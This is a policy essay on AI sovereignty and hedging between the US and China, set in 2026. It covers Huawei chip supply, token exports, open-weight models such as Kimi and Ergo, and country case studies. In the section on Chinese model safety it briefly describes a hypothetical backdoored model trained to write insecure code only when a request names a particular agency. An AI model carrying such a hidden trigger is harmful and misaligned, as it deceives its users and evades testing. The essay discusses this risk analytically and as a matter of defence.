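Foreign governments object more broadly to one country regulating what happens on another's soil, and they have successfully resisted it before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months. But those companies had turbines to deliver, whereas Malaysia needs Nvidia to supply the chips, and Nvidia would not ship them even if Malaysia passed a law declaring the November rule void on its territory.

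Washington can control access to new hardware much more easily than the use of Chinese models, mainly because it only has to refuse permission to a company in California. It does not have to win a case in Kuala Lumpur or send an inspector there. It can act even faster on cloud services and closed models, as the June order showed.

Countries can therefore hedge only where Washington's demand for exclusivity is narrow, where Washington does not enforce it, or where Washington would lose too much by enforcing it. A ministry that downloads Qwen but does not let Alibaba use its Nvidia chips is fairly safe for the first two reasons. A Gulf state with billions to invest in American data centres may be safe for the third. A country that wants large numbers of both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and has little that Washington needs, is in the weakest position, because its Huawei chips are easy to detect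 and Nvidia can stop shipping to it.

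## Whether China can be a second source of computing power

Washington's power over Nvidia's shipments would matter less if Huawei could take Nvidia's place. Huawei has begun seeking customers outside China, who have been able to rent its newest AI chips over the internet since 30 November 2026. But its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, it makes far fewer of them, and Chinese companies already want more than it can produce.

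### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can move data out of memory.

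Huawei sells two versions of its current chip, the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which has slower memory, suits the first stage, and the 950DT suits the second. The table compares both with Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, and Nvidia's B300. The 960DT figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) and the rest from Epoch AI. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

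| Chip | Release | Speed with 4-bit numbers (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | Already on sale | 13.5 | 8 |

The B300 calculates almost seven times as fast as the 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the two offer the same bandwidth for the money. This helps a hedging country, which mostly needs chips for inference. However, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If the $20,000 doesn't include that increase, the 950DT costs about $32,000, and the B300 offers both more computing speed and more bandwidth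 for the money.

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was faster on paper than the 950 that replaced it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 to reduce waste, since a single defect can ruin a large piece and the 950's Chinese manufacturer is less advanced than TSMC, which made many of the pieces for the 910C. DeepSeek's researchers found that even the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

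Huawei's 960DT should surpass Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth, but not in arithmetic speed. Nvidia will have newer chips by then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast on paper as Huawei's best.

Software widens the gap, because Nvidia's CUDA gets more of a chip's theoretical speed out of it than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei has made CANN open source and says it supports PyTorch and vLLM, two common tools for building and running models. But Huawei's AI chip ecosystem had only 5,270 monthly active developers in September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia counts its developers in the millions. Yu's twelve patches suggest that a country switching to Ascend in an emergency would need engineers who had used it, and it would struggle to find them.

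### Joining many weaker chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so even Nvidia's customers split each model across several. Each chip does part of the work and passes its results to the others. If the connections between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting, and adding more chips achieves little. But a large group of weak chips with fast connections can do the work of a small group of strong ones.

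Huawei's strategy is to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a long time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) describes a newer Huawei system with 1,024 chips. At 2 PFLOPS each, those chips would equal about 150 of Nvidia's B300s on paper, or about two of Nvidia's standard systems.

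This approach requires more electricity, space and engineering. The CloudMatrix 384 uses roughly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but delivers less than twice the computing power. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reports that a system of more than 8,000 Ascend 950s would fill 128 racks and 1,000 square metres. Signals have to cross that space quickly, so Huawei uses optical links. In its next system, it will put the optical parts right beside the processors, which Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* as a first for the industry. China has plenty of electricity for such machines, but Indonesia has had recent blackouts and would find them harder to run.

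Huawei has also had to shrink its plans. It had meant to connect 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in one system, but in September it announced a maximum of 4,096. Experts cited by the Taiwanese news site SETN blame limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory. These limits matter because Huawei needs large numbers of chips to make up for how weak each one is.

### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million. To account for the difference in quality, it converts the 2026 figures into the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Under the estimates most favourable to Huawei, its total is 6 percent of Nvidia's.

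This measure is a little unfair to Huawei because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory bandwidth. By Epoch AI's unit estimates, all the Ascend chips made in 2026 would together have about 8 percent of the bandwidth of that year's Nvidia chips, if every Nvidia chip matched the B300. Huawei therefore looks about twice as good for inference than it does by arithmetic alone, but it is still a small supplier.

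An earlier forecast gave similar numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) argued against selling Nvidia's H200 to China on the grounds that Huawei was falling behind. In its main scenario, Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. A second scenario, which the think tank considered very aggressive, doubled both numbers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches the aggressive scenario, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the two.

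The Council thus underestimated how many chips Huawei would make, but it was right about Huawei's position relative to Nvidia. It forecast that Huawei would produce under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 in its main scenario and about 4 percent in its aggressive one. Epoch AI's figure is 3.8 percent. The Council also expected the first Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved it up by three quarters (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch won't help foreign buyers much unless Huawei can make the chip in quantity.

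Huawei can probably get enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Controls on chip-making equipment limit the processors' quality more than their quantity. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does.

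High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips wired closely to the processor, is scarcer. US controls stop the leading suppliers from selling the latest kinds to China. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Only 320,000 are 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

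Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. Huawei would then have to replace the memory for more than a quarter of its output just to keep production level. The estimate for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei hasn't named the source of the HBM it ships.

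Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplied together, the 2028 ratios give Nvidia 99 times Huawei's computing power, which explains the forecast that Huawei would have about 1 percent as much as Nvidia without foreign memory.

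### How much China could spare

Most of this output goes first to Chinese customers. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. SETN reports that Eric Xu admitted Huawei could hardly meet demand in China and could not expand abroad in the short term.

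Demand for computing power is growing partly because people are using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, cites a Chinese estimate that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot does in an ordinary session. It also describes a "compute shortage" in China and rising cloud prices.

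The November US rule, meant to keep American chips away from China, may make the shortage worse. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would hurt China's AI industry in the short term, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Chinese companies that can no longer rent as many Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more Ascends at home, which could leave fewer for Malaysia.

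By commercial standards, then, China has no surplus. But a government can choose to export something that is scarce at home, and The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign, led by Huawei, to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. If Beijing reserved 5 percent of Huawei's 2026 output for friendly countries, they would get the equivalent of 44,000 H100s. That equals about 11,000 Nvidia chips of the kind sold this year, compared with the 170,000 going to the Batam campus in Indonesia.

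### Chips, cloud services and token exports

A country can buy Chinese computing power in three ways. The first is to buy the chips outright, which adds to K, the supply that would survive a cut-off. But the country has to wait for delivery and find the electricity to run them, and it will depend on Huawei for spare parts and software updates. It may also get into trouble with Washington, because US guidance advises against using Ascend chips. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

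A country can instead rent Ascend chips from Huawei's cloud. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers got access two months after Chinese ones. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Huawei's own engineers maintain the machines, so the customer avoids much of the trouble Yu had. But Huawei can close the customer's account, as Amazon can.

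A government has more control over rented machines if they are in its own country. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported in June that the company was studying such a deployment but would not give a date. By November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) listed Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as sites for new Huawei data centres with Ascend 950DTs. If Huawei builds them, the host governments could at least stop it from removing the machines, although they might find it hard to run them without Huawei.

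The third way is to buy finished answers from data centres inside China. Chinese officials and companies call this exporting tokens, because providers charge for each token a model reads or writes. People's Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) gives the example of a designer in Southeast Asia who asks an AI tool to clean up a product photo. The request goes to a server in China, which sends back the result.

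In November a data centre built for this trade opened in Shantou, on China's southern coast, next to a station where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. ServerNews puts its cost at 1 billion yuan ($150 million). The site is small, since even if all that money went on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would buy only 7,500.

*Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), an article for the state-run China Economic Net, describes a similar business in Nanning, near the Vietnamese border. Its owner, Runjian, has signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners and connects to Southeast Asia over a dedicated line. The article contrasts this with buying American chips, for which the wait in Vietnam has risen from 8 weeks to 26.

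Token exports avoid export controls on hardware because no chip crosses a border. The buyer doesn't need a licence, a data centre or extra electricity, and China could serve a new customer within days using machines that are already running. This makes token exports the fastest of the three ways to increase R, the supply that a second source can deliver in time.

But they add nothing to K. If Beijing ordered the operator to stop, or China Telecom to block the line, the buyer would have no hardware. While the service ran, the buyer would also be sending its citizens' questions to China. Runjian says it is working on encryption that would let it process requests it can't read, but until that exists, a government would be unwise to use the service for tax records or military work.

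Beijing is already making rules for the trade. China's National Data Administration has defined tokens as "settlement units" that businesses can measure, price and trade, and the first rules concern who may take part. According to the Jamestown article, rules on prices could be next. If Beijing controls who may sell tokens and at what price, it could use those powers to favour some foreign customers over others, or to put Chinese users first during a shortage.

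### Conditions Beijing might attach

China has often used trade to punish other governments. In 2010, rare earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat, although Beijing denied imposing a ban. In 2017, China pressured South Korean businesses after Seoul accepted an American missile defence system. Neither country had broken a contract with China.

More recently, China has built a formal system of export controls much like the American one. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States and told other countries not to pass them on. In October 2025 it claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a measure similar to the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended that measure a month later during the truce with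 Washington. On 1 December 2026 TechNode reported new Chinese export controls on certain robots and related technology.

Beijing has little reason to demand that customers give up American chips, because China can't replace them. It would be more likely to ask for something political, such as silence on Taiwan, support in WAICO or a refusal to enforce American sanctions. A country that used Chinese computing only as a backup might be able to accept such a condition without giving up much. If Washington then cut it off, it would have no other large supplier, and Beijing could ask for much more.

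Still, even an untrustworthy second supplier can serve as a hedge if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If Washington quarrelled with a single country, Beijing would probably be glad to help that country. In a war over Taiwan, however, TSMC might stop making Nvidia's chips just as China kept all its Ascend chips for itself. Chinese suppliers therefore offer much better protection against American pressure on a single country than against a general crisis.

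### How much one country would need

Indonesia, for example, had 274 megawatts of data centre capacity late last year, according to 富. The industry estimates that about 30 percent of this, or 82 megawatts, is ready for AI. Batam's 360 megawatts equal 2.1 kilowatts for each of its Nvidia accelerators. At that rate, 82 megawatts could run 39,000 accelerators.

By Epoch AI's figures, an average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has the computing power of 3.9 H100s. That would put Indonesia's AI capacity before Batam at about 150,000 H100s, and Batam would bring it to about 810,000. Suppose all of this capacity runs on American technology and serves Indonesian users, and its replacement must arrive within six months. If Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, it would make the equivalent of 440,000 H100s in that time.

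| Share of Indonesia's American computing to replace | Share of Huawei's six-month output needed, before Batam | Share needed, with Batam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 18 percent |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 55 percent |
| 100 percent | 34 percent | 184 percent |

The middle row matches the earlier example of a country that needs 70 units of computing power and would keep 40. The first column of results is probably too high, since not every AI-ready room is full of the newest chips. The second is certainly too high if foreign companies rent much of the Batam campus. If Indonesians used only a fifth of it, replacing 30 percent would take 19 percent of Huawei's output. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, all these shares would be roughly half as large. Poor software would raise them, and smaller Chinese chip makers such as Cambricon could supply a little.

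China could therefore be a second source for Indonesia at its level of demand before Batam, if Beijing were willing to give it about a tenth of Huawei's production for six months while Chinese companies went short of chips. With Batam in full use, Indonesia would need more than half of Huawei's production. If the United States issued a blanket order like the one in June and extended it to chips and cloud services, many countries would turn to Huawei at once. Ten countries with Indonesia's demand before Batam would need everything Huawei makes.

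## Whether models behind the frontier are good enough

Huawei can't make enough chips for the world, but anyone can copy a model whose weights are published. In November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had published the weights of its best model. A government that downloaded them will still have them whatever Washington, Beijing or Moonshot does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that providers can't change or retire a model that customers run themselves.

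Running a model behind the frontier on its own servers is the cheapest hedge available to a country. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model takes up 1.4 terabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the model, and a server with eight would leave room for the text it is processing. Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 per chip, so the eight chips would cost $320,000.

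### What a download does not secure

One such server could support an agency, but a country needs more chips to serve its whole economy, and those chips have to suit the model. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised its new open model for its own chips. Ergo also works with common software for running models, but it is unclear how easy it will be to run that way at first.

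A downloaded copy also stays the same after the download. If somebody finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can fix it for every customer, watch for misuse and ban offenders. Whoever runs an open model has to do this work themselves, and a small ministry may have no staff who can do it.

A model's licence can also limit how it is used. Under Kimi K3's licence, organisations can use the model internally without special conditions, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. A tax office could run K3 for its own staff, but a national cloud company offering it to firms across the country might first have to negotiate with a Chinese supplier.

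### The gap in months and in test scores

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The same month, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. More recent results fall between the two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

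The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, which can raise a model's score more than its ability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured distance from the frontier depends heavily on which tests are used. When Moonshot launched it on 23 October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to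 46. The new index also includes more scientific research, at which Kimi is weak, so leaked questions can't explain the whole drop.

Some open models are not Chinese. Mistral Large 4 is French, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, is American. Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, is also American and, according to Tunguz, has a permissive Apache licence. Amazon (2026) compared many of these models with the leading closed ones. The table gives some of its results, and higher scores are better.

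| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 89 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 73 | 70 | 58 | 76 |
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 78 | 74 | 59 | 75 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 59 | 65 | 39 | 85 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 36 | 21 | 3 | 70 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long tasks) | 13 | 21 | 8 | 73 |

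Ergo scored far behind the closed models even on Amazon's own private tests, though Amazon had an interest in choosing tests that Ergo does well on. Ergo is close enough to Kimi that a country could pick the American model and lose little on office work or ordinary coding, but it would lose more by picking Mistral. Washington could not recall a downloaded copy of Ergo, just as Beijing could not recall one of Kimi. A country can therefore protect itself against losing closed models without using Chinese technology, which makes an American demand for exclusivity much easier to accept at the model layer.

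The last row also shows why measuring a lag in months can mislead, since the same lag means a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. Ergo is well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April and scored only 7 on the very long tasks, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now scores 73. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

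### Why test scores differ from real work

Benchmarks can make open models look better than they are. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at its maximum effort, using more tokens than most people would pay for. Some tests are also too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 79 on GDPval-AA but almost nothing on the other tests in the table, so K3's near-tie with the leading models on GDPval-AA is weak evidence that it can replace them.

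Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones to unfamiliar problems. He was commenting on AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models was larger on long simulated cyberattacks than on narrow tasks. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The weaker model learns to answer the kinds of questions its developer asked the stronger one well, but this may not help it with other kinds.

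Benchmarks could also exaggerate the gap, for two reasons. First, their designers remove questions that the leading models always get right, but most offices mainly have easy questions. For one physics test, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 questions that seven frontier models solved every time and uses only the remaining 40. Second, the top scores are expensive to achieve. Opus 5.5's score falls from 58 to 35 at its lowest effort setting, which costs a tenth as much per task, so a customer saving money on Opus may get worse answers than Kimi would give.

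### Which uses need the frontier

Translation and office work can be done with models that lag behind the frontier. Kimi is within three points of the best closed model on both professional-work tests in the table. A ministry that summarises letters or translates forms needs reliable answers in the right language, and it can get better ones by training an open model further, as the Montreal researchers did for African languages. It doesn't need a new model every few months. It may not need a data centre either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier models within a year.

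The evidence on software is more mixed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as Anthropic's models. A bank that wants to fix bugs could probably use either these open models or Anthropic's. The gap is wider when the code has to be good enough for somebody else's project. On a private test of whether a codebase's maintainers would accept a change, the best open model scored 28 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent. A company that sells large, complicated software systems would suffer if its foreign competitors had Fable and it did not.

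The gaps are largest in scientific research. On Artificial Analysis's version of the research test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, Kimi 34 percent, and most open models less than 10 percent. A university might accept slower progress, but a drug company racing for a patent could lose it by coming second.

Whether a model behind the frontier is good enough for cyber defence depends on which model the attacker has. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so 20 times. A defender with K3 could miss flaws that a hostile state with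 a frontier model would find.

Defending against criminals is different, because many of them use open models too. AISI sees open models' lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. A country without those closed models loses this head start, unless the foreign companies that make its software use such models to fix the flaws. Even then, the fixes may not reach users in time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users could install the update. But open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

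There is less public evidence about military uses. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It judges them able to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy use and slow responses have limited their deployment. An army is at no disadvantage if its likely opponent has the same open models, but the lag could be as dangerous as it is in cyber defence if the opponent has frontier AI. Armies also need to run secret work on their own machines, which favours models they can download.

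### Whether a Chinese model is safe to use

An army has the most reason to worry about who trained its model. In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A model's parameters are numbers, and nobody can read them as they would a computer program. In principle, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a request mentions a particular agency, and testers who never mentioned that agency would see nothing wrong.

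Running the model locally prevents the developer from seeing the questions, but it does not make the answers trustworthy. A government could keep the model off the internet, test it on the tasks it would be used for, and have a model from another country check any code it writes. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Foreign buyers could read those assessments too, though the US government has commercial reasons to make Chinese models sound dangerous.

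The House report compares these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American phone networks and cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is weaker for simple applications, because removing a transmitter requires a site visit, while Kim found that developers replacing a model typically had to change two files. It fits better where an organisation has retrained the model and built much of its work around it. The risk seems acceptable for schools and tourist offices, but Ergo or Mistral would be a safer choice for the army and the power grid.

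### Competition and adoption

Leicht argued that the frontier matters because competition turns small differences in AI into large differences in profit. Customers' spending gives this some support. Each task on the Artificial Analysis index costs $10.04 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and $1.27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores only three points lower. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, so some customers evidently think the best model is worth several times the price.

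But American companies also provide the best evidence against it. They compete fiercely and can buy any model, yet the House report found that Chinese open models are widely used across the US economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Still, these companies can use Kimi for routine work and switch to Claude when Kimi fails, which a country that had lost access to Claude could not do.

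The opposing argument is that most of AI's value comes from how widely people use it. Chatham House says AI brings national advantages only when adoption is wide and effective, and cites Indonesia as a large market held back by gaps in skills and literacy. Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 to each organisation that uses it, and an open model 85. If 20 percent of organisations adopt the frontier model, the average gain across all organisations is 20. If the open model's lower price and local versions raise adoption to 40 percent, the average gain is 34.

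This calculation assumes that one organisation's gain doesn't depend on what its rivals have. That is reasonable for hospitals and schools, but wrong for a company racing for a patent. Most poor countries have few such companies, so adoption is the bigger problem for them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarises a June workshop, concludes that many countries have not worked out in their national plans which uses need frontier models. It suggests that countries relying mostly on open models may still want guaranteed access to the best closed ones for a few special purposes.

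### Whether the supply of open models will last

Open models are useful as a long-term hedge only if developers keep releasing them. Training costs are rising, but followers can still spend much less than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index.

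Lost revenue is a bigger threat, because once the weights are public, other companies can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Chinese developers have begun to protect their income. Artificial Analysis reported in July that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. Moonshot also sold K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights. Alibaba has kept some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, closed.

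Fear of misuse could make open models less useful even if developers keep publishing them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5 to 81 percent. Defenders need many of the same skills, so such cuts weaken the hedge in cyber defense, where lagging behind the frontier already matters.

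Washington also wants to stop distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, and the president's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, K3's poor results on hacking tests support the accusation. A shortage of computing power could also explain those results. If the report is right, effective curbs on distillation would leave Chinese models further behind American ones but would not end their open release.

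The same report describes open release as a Chinese state strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the money-making stage has begun. If so, Beijing would have more reason to keep models open while it is winning users than afterwards. So far the clearest moves towards closed release have come from companies rather than Beijing. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, American firms could fill some of the gap, since Amazon can profit from Ergo by renting out the chips it runs on. The House report also calls for an American alternative.

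If the supply of new models did stop, the last model a country downloaded would lose value faster for some tasks than for others. GPT-5.5, released in April, still scores within eight points of the best current model on professional tasks, but only a tenth of that model's score on very long tasks.

### When the lag costs less than dependence

An open model is the better everyday choice when the value lost each year to its lag behind the frontier is smaller than the expected yearly loss from a cut-off. Suppose a permit office gets 100 units of value a year from a frontier model and 97 from an open one, and would lose 40 units in a sudden cut-off. At the 15 percent risk that an aligned country faced in the earlier example, the office would lose an expected 6 units a year by depending on the frontier model and 3 by using the open one, so it should use the open model.

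A drug-research institute that gets 100 a year in value from the frontier model and only 60 from the open one would give up 40 a year by switching to the open model to avoid the same expected loss of 6. It should use the frontier model and keep the open one ready on its own server. That backup would let it continue some of its work after a cut-off, but would not stop it from falling behind rivals that still had the frontier model.

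## What happened to countries that dealt with both sides

Few governments have tried to hedge by doing more than downloading a model. Kazakhstan has joined both American and Chinese AI groups, Malaysia plans to build one national AI system on Chinese technology and another on American technology, and Singapore uses Chinese models while keeping close ties to the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia once dealt freely with Chinese technology companies, then loosened some of those ties to get Nvidia's chips.

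| Country | From the United States | From China | What Washington wanted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips, a place in Pax Silica | Investment, a place in WAICO | A choice between the two groups | No public sign that it has left either |
| Malaysia | Nvidia chips, American data centres | A place in WAICO, perhaps Huawei chips | A role for American companies in its national AI project | Planning two national systems, with no supplier contract announced |
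| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia chips, the Stargate data centre | Open models, telecoms equipment | Removal of Chinese hardware from its main AI company | Dependent on American chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips | Open models, cloud services | Security and reporting guarantees | Dependent on American chips |
| Singapore | Chips, cloud services, a place in Pax Silica | Open models | Controls on chips that might reach China | Its companies need licences for advanced chips |

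### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica. Fortune reports that three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of WAICO. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat.

The American side provides the computing power. Stan (2026), in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*, identifies the company behind the "data center valley" deal as Firebird, a start-up partly owned by Nvidia. On 2 November, AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reported that Firebird had obtained an export licence for 45,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. AiSeek is a news-summary site and relied on a single source, so the number may be wrong. If it is right, the licence covers nearly as many GPUs as the 50,000 that the abandoned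 AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Kazakhstan without a special agreement.

Kazakhstan has not yet lost its American chips over its membership of WAICO, China's organisation. The Commerce Department either approved this licence after July, knowing that Kazakhstan had joined, or approved it earlier and has not publicly withdrawn it.

China has mostly provided money. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. On 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing, the two countries signed more than 70 commercial agreements worth over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Digital Infrastructure*. The agreements cover transport, finance and farming as well as AI and digital infrastructure, so the total is a poor guide to how much computing Kazakhstan will get.

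Washington objects to Kazakhstan's WAICO membership. *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the country's double membership set off "alarm bells" in Washington, two months after American officials had celebrated the country as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia. In August, Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter on exclusivity, and in October the department made much the same point publicly. There is no public record of a penalty.

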